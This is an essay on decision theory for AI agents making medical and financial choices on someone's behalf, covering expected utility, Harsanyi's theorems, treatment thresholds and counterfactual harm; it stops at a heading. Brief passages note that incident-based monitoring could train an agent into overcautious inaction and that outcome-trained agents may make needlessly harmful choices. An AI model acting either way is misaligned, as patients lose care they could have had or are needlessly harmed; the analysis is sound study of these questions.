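# When an AI agent may take a risk for someone's benefit

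## The question and a worked example

Starting someone on a new medicine, moving their savings or booking them an operation can be a good bet for them and still leave them worse off than if nobody had acted. Philosophers, doctors and courts have long argued about when one person may take such a risk on another's behalf. The question now applies to AI agents too, because developers are building them to make such decisions without a human approving each one.

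*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and acts on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. Someone other than the user may gain or lose from the agent's action, as when a clinic requests work that affects its patients. It therefore helps to have a separate term, the affected person, for anyone the action may leave better or worse off.

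Medicine offers clear cases, a few of which are already under way. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot programme that Utah announced in January 2026, in which an autonomous AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check the agent's work in the first phase. Even so, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah in March to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is funding a more ambitious four-year, $62.7 million programme to build agents that look after heart-failure patients between visits. The agency wants clinicians to be able to trust these agents to adjust medications on their own.

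### A thousand patients

This example and its figures are invented. An AI agent manages the medicines of 1,000 similar patients at a clinic. If the agent leaves their prescriptions alone, 100 patients will have a stroke. If it switches them all to a different drug, it will prevent 60 of those strokes but cause a serious bleed in 10 patients who would otherwise have stayed well. A bleed is exactly as bad as a stroke, and the two drugs differ in no other way. May the agent make the switch?

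| Number of patients | If the agent leaves the drug alone | If the agent switches the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Stroke | Well |
| 10 | Well | Bleed |
| 40 | Stroke | Stroke |
| 890 | Well | Well |

Serious events fall from 100 to 50. Nobody can tell the patients apart beforehand, so each faces a 10% risk of a serious event on the old drug and a 5% risk on the new one. That 5% consists of a 4% risk of a stroke that the new drug fails to prevent and a 1% risk of a bleed. The 1% is each patient's chance of ending up worse off because of the switch.

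The expected benefit of an action is the average of its possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. Count a serious event avoided as +1 and a serious event caused as −1. For one patient, the switch then has an expected benefit of

(0.06 × 1) + (0.01 × −1) + (0.93 × 0) = 0.05,

which comes to 50 events avoided across the 1,000. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes the general form of this sum. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice under risk, tells an agent to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

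The baseline is the alternative we compare an outcome with to decide whether someone is worse off. It is usually doing nothing or following standard practice, and in the example it is leaving the drug unchanged. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, choose the baseline to fit the question. They use a placebo to measure the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice to measure the harm a negligent decision does. Changing the baseline can turn an expected benefit into an expected loss. Suppose other clinics already use a third drug, on which only 30 patients in 1,000 have a serious event. The agent's switch still has an expected benefit of 0.05 per patient compared with doing nothing, but −0.02 compared with using the third drug.

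Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters morally, in itself, that a person is worse off than she could have been. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, argues that it does, against consequentialists such as Derek Parfit, who judge actions by their outcomes. Otsuka also holds that the overall goodness of a distribution matters, regardless of who occupies which place in it.

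### Good on average and bad for someone

Whether the switch is good for a particular patient depends partly on when one asks. Ex ante, judged by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, the switch is good for all 1,000 patients because it halves everyone's risk. Ex post, judged by how people actually end up, it is good for 60 patients, bad for 10 and neutral for the other 930. The 10 who bleed were right to like their odds, but they are still worse off, and the benefit to the 60 does not compensate them.

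The total number of events doesn't show how those events came about. Another drug that prevents 50 strokes and causes no bleeds would also bring the count from 100 down to 50, so its expected benefit would be the same 0.05, but nobody would end up worse off for taking it. A trial that only counted serious events would find no difference between the two drugs. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Four in five patients survive on either treatment, but 10% of patients given the second die when they would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues use the term counterfactual harm for this kind of loss, in which someone does worse than they would have under the baseline.

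An average can also misstate the risk for some people. Suppose all 10 bleeds will occur within a recognisable group of 100 patients, say those with weak kidneys, while the strokes fall evenly across the clinic. In that group, 10 patients would have had a stroke on the old drug. On the new one, 4 still have a stroke and 10 bleed, so the group's risk rises from 10% to 14%. For the other 900 patients, it falls from 10% to 4%. The clinic's total is still 50 events and the average expected benefit is the same, but for those 100 patients, the expected harm of switching exceeds the expected benefit even before they switch.

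Real patients might also dispute the example's assumption that a bleed is exactly as bad as a stroke. The switch prevents six strokes for every bleed it causes, so its expected benefit is negative for someone who considers a bleed more than six times as bad as a stroke, even though the medical probabilities are the same as everyone else's.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the agent can reach every patient by message, it can give them the figures and seek informed consent, meaning permission given freely by someone who is able to decide and knows the important risks and alternatives. Some will say no. If 100 of the 1,000 refuse, they keep their 10% risk, and the clinic should expect 55 serious events instead of 50. It also matters what patients agree to. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a Utah pilot of first-time acne prescriptions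 in which patients give informed consent before the AI has drawn up a treatment plan, so they agree to the process without knowing which drug it will propose. Some patients cannot answer because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, and others may have a stroke before they reply. For these patients, the agent can at best estimate what they would have wanted.

Now suppose a blood test can identify the 10 patients who will bleed. If the agent can prescribe for each patient separately, it can keep those 10 on the old drug and switch the other 990, which reduces serious events to 40 and removes the dilemma. The dilemma remains if the agent must set one policy for everybody, perhaps because the clinic can stock only one of the drugs. Switching everybody still means 50 events instead of 100, but 10 identifiable people would go from certain good health to a certain bleed, and the average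 improvement gives them no reason to accept that.

The expected total is the same whether or not anyone knows who the 10 are. Thoma notes a related worry about expected utility theory. When one of two people must be harmed and the two outcomes are equally bad, the theory appears unable to distinguish harming one of them for certain from tossing a fair coin, although the coin seems fairer. How much identification should count is disputed. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, rejects an argument by the philosopher Johann Frick that identified lives should, as a matter of principle, have priority over unidentified ones.

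In every version so far, the patients who run the risk also stand to gain. But the 10 bleeds could happen to other people, for example if switching the drug used up a scarce medicine that 1,000 patients at a neighbouring clinic depend on. The two clinics together would still have 50 fewer serious events. The agent's own patients would do even better than before, with their risk falling from 10% to 4%, but each patient at the neighbouring clinic would take on an extra 1% risk and get no benefit. The agent could truthfully tell its own patients, but not the neighbouring clinic's, that the gamble was in their interests.

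*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, by Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey, centres on this contrast between a one-person case and a two-person case. In the first, the same individual faces the risk of a burden and has the chance of a gain. In the second, one individual faces the risk and another has the chance. Algander and Reisner summarise an influential claim by Otsuka and Voorhoeve that it is always permissible to maximise expected utility when only one person's welfare is at stake. When several people's welfare is at stake, according to this claim, it may be permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to help those who are worse off even if this somewhat reduces total welfare.

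The 1,000-patient example partly fits both descriptions. Before the outcomes are known (ex ante), it looks like a thousand one-person cases, in each of which a patient accepts a 1% chance of a bleed for a 6% chance of avoiding a stroke. Afterward (ex post), it looks like a case with many people, in which 60 have avoided a stroke and 10 others have had a bleed. Much of the disagreement about what the agent should do is about which description it should act on.

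The number of decisions also matters. For a single patient, there is a 93% chance that the switch makes no difference, a 6% chance that it helps and a 1% chance that it harms. If 1,000 patients face those odds independently, the switch helps 60 and harms 10 on average. The chance that it fails to reduce the number of serious events is then below one in a billion, and the chance that it harms at least one patient is above 99.99%. An agent with one patient is taking a small risk of hurting somebody, whereas a developer who sets the behaviour of an agent with thousands of patients can be practically sure that it will do good overall but also hurt somebody.

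Thoma draws a matching distinction between individuals, who would otherwise have faced such choices one at a time, and the designers and regulators who settle many of them at once. Her examples of repeated choices, like the calculation here, assume that the cases are independent. But if the agent has misjudged how often the new drug causes bleeding, the same error applies to every patient, and treating more patients compounds it.

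### Five answers

Five broad answers are available to the question of whether the agent may switch the drug.

- The agent should choose whatever has the highest expected benefit, which in the basic example means switching.
- It should give the harm it causes more weight than an equal amount of good, and switch only if the 60 prevented strokes still outweigh the 10 bleeds on those terms.
- It should ask the patients first and switch only those who agree.
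- It should switch only if it could justify the risk to each patient separately, including the ones who may bleed.
- It should keep to its developer's rules about what an agent may do on its own authority, and refer the decision to a human where those rules call for it.

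## Acting whenever the expected benefit is positive

Under the simplest of the five answers, the agent calculates the expected benefit and acts if it is positive, regardless of which patients have the bleeds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of argument for choosing this way. One is that it follows from axioms of rational choice, and the other is that people who do it do better in the long run.

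The long-run argument is familiar in medicine. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, notes that doctors cannot always be right, so some patients would have done better on a different treatment. It recommends the strategy that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions, which means choosing whatever has the largest average benefit across all patients. An AI agent with thousands of patients soon makes enough decisions for the outcomes to average out. That doesn't happen for a patient who faces the choice once, so the case for her has to come from the axioms.

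### What the axioms require

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or rates them equal.
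- Transitivity: someone who rates A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also rates A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both leaves A better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. No outcome is so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

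The utilities come from gambles. Full health is scored at 1 and immediate death at 0. Suppose a patient thinks that living with the effects of a stroke is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. A stroke then has a utility of 0.8 for her. Suppose also that a treatment would give her a 50% chance of full health and a 50% chance of a stroke. Independence lets us replace the stroke with the gamble she rates as its equal, which leaves a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Every treatment reduces in this way to a single chance of full health, which is its expected utility, and she should want the treatment for which that chance is highest.

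The numbers come from the patient's own choices between gambles, so they already reflect some of her caution about death and disability. Many people are more cautious than the axioms allow, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

### From one patient to a thousand

The axioms cover only one person's gambles. At the clinic, the agent also has to know whether it may add up different people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for doing so.

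Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace the earlier argument to a few lines in a 1953 paper. In it, an observer has to choose for a group without knowing which member she will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. If she is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, she will choose whatever gives the group the highest average utility. Faced with the 1,000 patients, she would choose the switch, because it halves her risk. Her risk would be halved even if all the bleeds fell on the 100 patients with weak kidneys, since she has only a one-in-ten chance of being one of them. The philosopher John Rawls later put people behind a similar veil of ignorance, but concluded that they would try to make the worst position as good as possible.

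Harsanyi's 1955 argument needs no imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. So does the ranking of gambles as better or worse for each individual.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this principle ex ante Pareto.)

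The overall ranking therefore matches a sum of individual utilities, given a suitable scale for each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof shows why the utilities are added. Suppose Ann and Bob are both sick, and the outcome in which neither is cured has a value of 0. The first gamble has a 50% chance of curing both and a 50% chance of curing neither. The second has a 50% chance of curing only Ann and a 50% chance of curing only Bob. Each patient has a 50% chance of a cure in both gambles, so by the third premise the gambles are equally good overall. By the first premise, their expected utilities must then be equal. Half the value of curing both therefore equals half the value of curing only Ann plus half the value of curing only Bob, so the value of curing both is the sum of the other two values.

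In the basic clinic example, the switch halves everyone's risk, so the third premise alone implies that it is better. The theorem is needed when the switch improves some patients' prospects and worsens others'. If the agent must set one policy and the patients with weak kidneys will have all the bleeds, the switch adds 4 expected events among those 100 patients and removes 54 among the other 900. Anyone who accepts the three premises and gives equal weight to equal losses has to call that an improvement.

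Harsanyi's three premises do not require an agent to give everyone's utilities equal weight. An agent that counted one patient's utilities a thousand times as heavily as anyone else's would satisfy all three. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule this out with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

Critics have also attacked the premises. Someone who values equality for its own sake would distinguish between the two gambles with Ann and Bob, because the patients always end up equally well off in the first and never in the second. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the overall ranking has to satisfy the axioms. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument but denied that it supports utilitarianism, since utilities that measure choices between gambles may not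 measure well-being. If utility rises more slowly as well-being increases, the sum of utilities gives priority to people who are badly off. Greaves replies that "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity until decision theory supplied one, and that the dispute is largely about words.

I think Sen's point matters less for the agent than for the utilitarian, because an agent can add up utilities without settling whether they are also amounts of well-being. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw out a practical consequence. The curve that makes an agent cautious with one patient's well-being also makes it favour the worse off when it chooses between patients. On Harsanyi's premises, a developer can't set the agent's caution separately from how much it favours the worse off.

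### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be for treatment to have the higher expected utility. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient is sick. Then:

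Expected utility of treating = p × U(sick, treated) + (1 − p) × U(well, treated)

Expected utility of not treating = p × U(sick, untreated) + (1 − p) × U(well, untreated)

Write B for the net benefit of treating someone who is sick, U(sick, treated) − U(sick, untreated). Write H for the net harm of treating someone who is well, U(well, untreated) − U(well, treated). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

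p × B − (1 − p) × H,

which is positive whenever p is greater than H/(H + B).

Suppose that treatment raises a sick patient's utility by 0.40 and lowers a well patient's by 0.02. Treatment then has a positive expected benefit when the chance of sickness is above 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. Now take 1,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of being sick. Treating them all gives the 50 sick patients a total gain of 20 and the 950 well patients a total loss of 19. A doctor following the rule would treat them all, even though 95% of them would end up slightly worse off.

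Thresholds this low are not unusual. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lungs if the patient could not have the definitive test. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which software predicts a patient's risk and the illustrative losses are 95 for a missed disease, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for correctly not intervening. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5 − 0 = 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 5.9%.

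The formula needs adjusting for the stroke example because it concerns whether a patient will have a stroke, not whether she already has a disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the original version can count the same outcome twice in such cases. Their alternative divides the risk of harm from the treatment by the proportion of bad events the treatment prevents. The new drug causes a bleed in 1% of patients and prevents 60% of strokes, so it is worth taking for anyone whose risk of a stroke is above 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7%. The clinic's patients have a 10% risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues also account for the patient's values by multiplying the harm by how bad she considers it relative to the event the drug prevents. For someone who thinks a bleed is six times as bad as a stroke, the threshold rises to exactly 10%.

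Sometimes it is better to find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third option, with one threshold between withholding treatment and testing and another between testing and treating immediately. A test is worth doing only if its result could change whether the patient should be treated. An agent wastes the patient's time if it orders scans or asks for records that could not change its decision.

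Djulbegovic and colleagues admit that the threshold model is not widely used in clinical practice, where doctors' actual thresholds often differ greatly from the calculated ones. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, observe that people accept expected utility more readily for decisions about populations than for decisions about individuals. An agent with thousands of patients makes both kinds of decision at once.

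### Finding out what an outcome is worth to the patient

The formulas are only as reliable as the utilities put into them. One way to measure utilities is the standard gamble, in which an interviewer asks a patient to choose between living in some state of health for certain and risking death for a chance of something better. *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration* reports a recent example involving an operation that removes the eye and surrounding tissue. Patients chose between the operation with a guaranteed ten years of life and an imaginary medicine that would either give them ten years in good health or kill them. The interviewer began with a 90% risk of death and lowered it ten percentage points at a time until the patient could not decide. A patient who cannot decide at 30% is giving life after the operation a utility of 0.7.

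The time trade-off method leaves out the gamble. People instead judge how many years of good health would be as good as a longer life in poor health. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a man with chronic pancreatitis who was expected to live another 20 years. He considered those years in pain equivalent to 12 without it, so each counted as 0.6 of a healthy year. Health economists call a year weighted this way a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY.

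Surgery had a 60% chance of ending the patient's pain but a 5% chance of killing him. The primer values surgery at 16.8 healthy years and continuing with medicine at 12. The surgery figure leaves out the risk of death, and multiplying it by the 95% chance of survival lowers it to about 16.0, which is still higher than the figure for medicine. His surgeons had been reluctant to operate because of that risk, but they changed their minds when they saw the analysis.

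But the two methods measure different things. The man's answer about 12 and 20 years shows how he views life in pain, but not how he feels about a 5% chance of dying next week. If that risk frightened him enough, an operation with a higher QALY total could still have a lower expected utility for him.

### Lung cancer and five-year survival

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) found this problem in the treatment of lung cancer. Surgery could offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but some patients would die from the operation itself. The researchers interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When they combined these attitudes with survival data for each treatment, radiotherapy was the better choice for several patients.

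An example with invented figures shows how that can happen.

| Outcome | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies at once | 10% | 0% |
| Lives 2 years | 50% | 75% |
| Lives 10 years | 40% | 25% |

Surgery has a higher five-year survival rate than radiotherapy (40% against 25%) and a longer average survival (5 years against 4). Suppose that a patient with two years to live would accept at most a 30% risk of immediate death for a 70% chance of living ten years. If ten years has a utility of 1 and immediate death 0, two years has a utility of 0.7 for her. Surgery carries a 10% risk of immediate death, with a 50% chance of two years and a 40% chance of ten, so its expected utility is (0.5 × 0.7) + 0.4 = 0.75. Radiotherapy offers a 75% chance of two years and a 25% chance of ten. Its expected utility is (0.75 × 0.7) + 0.25 = 0.775, so she should choose radiotherapy.

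Using average life-years in place of her utilities assumes that the tenth year is worth as much to her as the first. Someone who felt that way would be willing to trade a certain two years for a gamble with an 80% chance of immediate death and a 20% chance of ten years. Few people would make that trade. The axioms don't require valuing each year equally either, so the 1978 study is evidence against maximising survival statistics, not against expected utility. In fact, the researchers were arguing for expected utility. Pauker and McNeil (1981) later criticised both five-year survival and life expectancy for ignoring patients' preferences, and used utility theory to include them.

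A related study looked at the choice between surgery and radiation for throat cancer. Surgery offered better survival, while radiation kept the patient's speech normal or nearly normal but left only 30 to 40% alive after three years. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers) and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices. An agent that picked the treatment with the best survival for everyone would choose wrongly for roughly one in five of these volunteers.

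The lung cancer result may not carry over to today's patients. Near-term risks now look fairly small. Pharmacy Times reports that 2.1% of 76,623 patients with early-stage lung cancer died within 30 days of surgery, compared with 0.7% of 8,216 who had targeted radiation. The gap was about three percentage points for patients over 80. Attitudes can also differ. The lung cancer patients studied by Powell (2015) were willing to accept a high risk of dying around the time of surgery, but they tended not to believe that the bad outcomes would happen to them, and their decisions seemed to have little to do with their understanding of the risks.

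Patients' choices can be a poor guide to their utilities. If a patient accepts a 10% risk of death because she doesn't think it applies to her, the agent can infer very little about how bad she thinks death would be. In their work on fitting AI agents to users' attitudes to risk, Clatterbuck and colleagues add that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different methods of eliciting preferences give inconsistent results. An agent could reasonably treat an elicited utility as an estimate with a margin of error, and check whether its decision would change anywhere within that margin.

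### Who loses when the agent does nothing

Even if the utilities are exactly right, people can object that the rule doesn't account for who loses. It gives the same result when all the bleeds happen at the neighbouring clinic, whose patients gain nothing.

Part of this complaint is about careless averaging. If the agent can prescribe separately for each patient, then under the rule it should keep the 100 patients with weak kidneys on the old drug. That leaves 10 expected events among them and 36 among the other 900, for a total of 46, compared with 50 if everyone switches. So an agent that maximises expected benefit has good reason to look for the people its policy is bad for. It sacrifices them only when it can't tell who they are or can't treat them differently.

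For those remaining cases, defenders of the rule reply that doing nothing can also harm people. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* notes that treatment may harm someone who doesn't have the disease, while withholding it may deny an effective cure to someone who does. At the clinic, leaving the prescriptions unchanged spares 10 people a bleed, but 60 others have a stroke that the new drug would have prevented.

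The 60 prevented strokes are much harder to see than the 10 bleeds. If the agent switches the drug, every bleed happens to a patient who recently started a medicine that causes bleeding, so the family, the doctor and whoever writes the incident report will connect the two. If the agent doesn't switch, 100 patients have strokes, as the clinic expected. Nobody can tell which 60 of them the new drug would have protected, and none has any particular reason to complain about the agent. A developer who judged the agent by its incident reports would see 10 serious events from switching and none from not switching, and might well train it to do nothing.

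I find this reply convincing. An agent that ignores the 60 because nobody can name them is plainly making a mistake, one that ordinary monitoring will encourage. But the reply shows only that both groups matter. Someone can agree that the 60 strokes matter and still think that causing a bleed is worse than failing to prevent a stroke.

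## Giving extra weight to harm the action causes

Philosophers discuss that thought as the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and often test it with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Steering saves four lives on balance but kills someone who was in no danger. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) find the same idea in the medical maxim "first, do no harm". On their reading, a doctor who follows it considers a patient's death worse if the patient would have lived untreated than if treatment would have saved them.

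If the maxim were an absolute ban, it would rule out most drugs and operations, because most leave somebody worse off. An agent can instead give extra weight to the harm it causes and act when the benefit still outweighs that harm. To do this, it needs a measure of harm, and statisticians disagree about whether a sound one exists.

### Measuring harm

Richens and colleagues start from a common philosophical definition: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To turn this into a number, they take the outcome she actually gets, y, and ask what might have happened to her under the baseline. Each possible baseline outcome, y*, has some probability, given everything that did happen. The counterfactual harm is

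h = Σ P(y* under the baseline, given what happened) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

where U is how good an outcome is for her. The "max" sets a term to zero whenever she did at least as well as she would have under the baseline, so a chance that the action helped her can't cancel a chance that it hurt her. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

The sums below are for the two treatments with equal survival rates, the safe one that never kills and the lethal one that sometimes does.

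| Share of all patients | Safe treatment | Lethal treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The lethal treatment kills a fifth of all patients, and half of those would have recovered on their own, which gives the 10%. The last row illustrates a theorem that Richens and colleagues prove for any action and any baseline:

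expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm.

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to causing more harm if the benefit rises by the same amount. Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. Since U already includes the harm once, the penalty brings its total weight to 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the safe treatment scores 0.30 and the lethal one 0.40 − (2 × 0.10) = 0.20. Any λ above zero breaks the tie, and λ = 0 gives plain expected utility.

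### Harm aversion and risk aversion

A harm-averse agent can behave very differently from a risk-averse one. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She hands the investment to an AI assistant, which can multiply her stake by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80.

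An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant scores each option by Alice's expected return minus a penalty for variance. With a penalty of 0.004 per unit of variance, leaving the investment alone scores 100 − 40 = 60, the clever trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, and cancelling scores 80. No multiple of the stake scores above 63, so the assistant cancels. It doesn't make the clever trade at any level of risk aversion, even though the trade can't leave Alice worse off, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

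A harm-averse assistant penalises only losses relative to leaving Alice's investment alone. Depending on λ, the weight it gives to harm, it either multiplies her stake or makes the clever trade. It never lowers her expected return.

Giving extra weight to harm doesn't make the assistant cautious. Multiplying the stake by 20 adds $1,900 to the expected return and only about $158 of expected harm, so the assistant still takes the larger gamble unless λ is at least about 12. If Alice dreads losing $2,000, she needs an assistant that is also risk-averse.

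### A lower dose

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to the pooled results of randomised trials. With no drug as the baseline, the dose with the greatest expected improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. Setting λ to 100 lowered the selected dose to 17.3 mg. They defend this very large λ on the grounds that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

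Near the best dose, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. "Harm" here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, so side effects are not counted. One dose reduction halved the expected harm and lost 0.2% of the effect, and a larger one removed 90% of the harm and lost 2% of the effect. This is a good argument for considering harm separately, but the figures come from a model, and nobody has tested the resulting doses on patients.

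Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, training an AI agent on any objective that scores only actions and their actual outcomes will lead it to make needlessly harmful choices after some change in its environment, even if the developer retrains it there. An objective that marks down deaths following the lethal treatment is one example, so a developer can't rely on it to teach harm aversion. Checking the result of the training is also hard. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer can't infer from an agent's behaviour alone how much harm it expects its decisions to cause.

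### What a trial can and can't tell the agent

In the 1,000-patient example, the switch has an expected benefit of 0.06 per patient and an expected harm of 0.01. A harm-averse agent should switch if

0.06 − (1 + λ) × 0.01 > 0,

which means if λ is below 5. With λ = 2, it counts each of the 10 bleeds three times, and 60 prevented strokes still outweigh 30. With λ = 6, it leaves the drug alone and accepts 50 more serious events to avoid causing 10.

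But this calculation uses a table showing how each patient would fare on both drugs. No doctor has such a table, because a trial gives some patients the old drug and others the new one. Suppose the agent knows only the totals: 10% of patients had a serious event on the old drug and 5% on the new one. At one extreme, everyone who has an event on the new drug would also have had one on the old drug, so the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.05. At the other extreme, none of them would have had an event on the old drug, so the harm is 0.05 and the benefit is 0.10. The totals are consistent with both extremes and everything in between.

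Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the rule amounts to treating whenever the harm is below the average improvement divided by λ, so the agent may need only an upper limit on the harm, not the exact figure. Here the average improvement and the upper limit on the harm are both 0.05, so from the totals alone the agent can be sure that the switch is right only if λ is below 1.

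Medical knowledge can narrow the gap. If the agent also knows that the new drug never causes a stroke, then the 40 patients who have strokes on it would have had them anyway. Only the 10 bleeds can count as harm, so the upper limit falls to 0.01 and the switch is right for any λ below 5.

When the limits leave the matter open, Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some other policy. The answer then depends on the other policy. Suppose that the agent has only the trial totals:

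- Compared with never switching, it should switch if λ is below 1.
- Compared with an ideal policy that knows the true harm, it should switch if λ is below 2. Switching could then cost at most 0.05λ − 0.05, and not switching at most 0.05.
- Compared with always switching, it should switch whatever λ is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data on right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic test. Their method recommended the test for substantially different sets of patients depending on the weight given to harm and the comparison policy.

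### Judging by expected outcomes alone

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative they call interventionist harm. A treatment does this kind of harm if, given everything relevant the doctor knows about a patient, her expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it. Switching the clinic's drug does no such harm to a typical patient, whose risk falls from 10% to 5%. It would do such harm to the patients with weak kidneys if the agent knew that their risk would rise to 14%.

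This may be closer to how medicine already works. Doctors who take due care don't violate "do no harm" every time a patient would have done better on another treatment. If a trial finds two treatments equally good on average, a doctor may use either, although each probably suits some patients better. Malpractice law in the United States seems to favour the counterfactual definition, since the test is whether the patient would have avoided the injury "but for" the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a high probability isn't enough for liability, and that the two definitions agree when the outcome of each treatment is certain.

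They also object that nobody can check whether counterfactual harm occurred. A patient who bleeds on the new drug never learns whether she would have had a stroke on the old one, so she can't find out whether the agent harmed her. They warn that when the outcome at stake is death, policies that give extra weight to harm will generally lead to more deaths.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They doubt there is any fact about what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment, unless the present state of the universe fixes everything that follows. Even if there is one, we can learn little about it from trials. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without, so the treatment might harm nobody or as many as 21% of patients.

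Their simplest criticism is ethical. Treating every patient whose chance of recovery the treatment improves produces the most recoveries possible with the information available, so any rule that recommends something else must produce fewer. The arithmetic is right, but it settles the matter only for someone who cares only about the number of recoveries. A harm-averse doctor knowingly gives up some recoveries to avoid causing harm.

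### Hidden harm

Dawid and Senn were arguing against a proposal in *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022). Suppose 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The death rates would be the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

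Mueller and Pearl point out that data from outside the trial can sometimes tell the two apart. Imagine that patients who choose for themselves all survive, whether or not they take the drug. If the drug did nothing, 10% of them would have died whatever they chose. So the drug must save some people and kill others, and the patients must have some way of knowing which group they are in.

In their *Rejoinder* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that a doctor can reach the same conclusion without considering counterfactual harm, by asking each patient which option he would choose. Those who would take the drug survive on it, so every death in the trial's treatment arm must be among patients who would have declined it. For them the drug is bad on average, and she should withhold it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether the data show any harm.

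Both sides can use the extra data and can identify the patients whom a treatment hurts on average. Their remaining disagreement is over how much to count the losses of patients whom nobody can identify. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm* that Dawid and Senn's rule is the harm-averse rule with λ set to zero.

### Russian roulette

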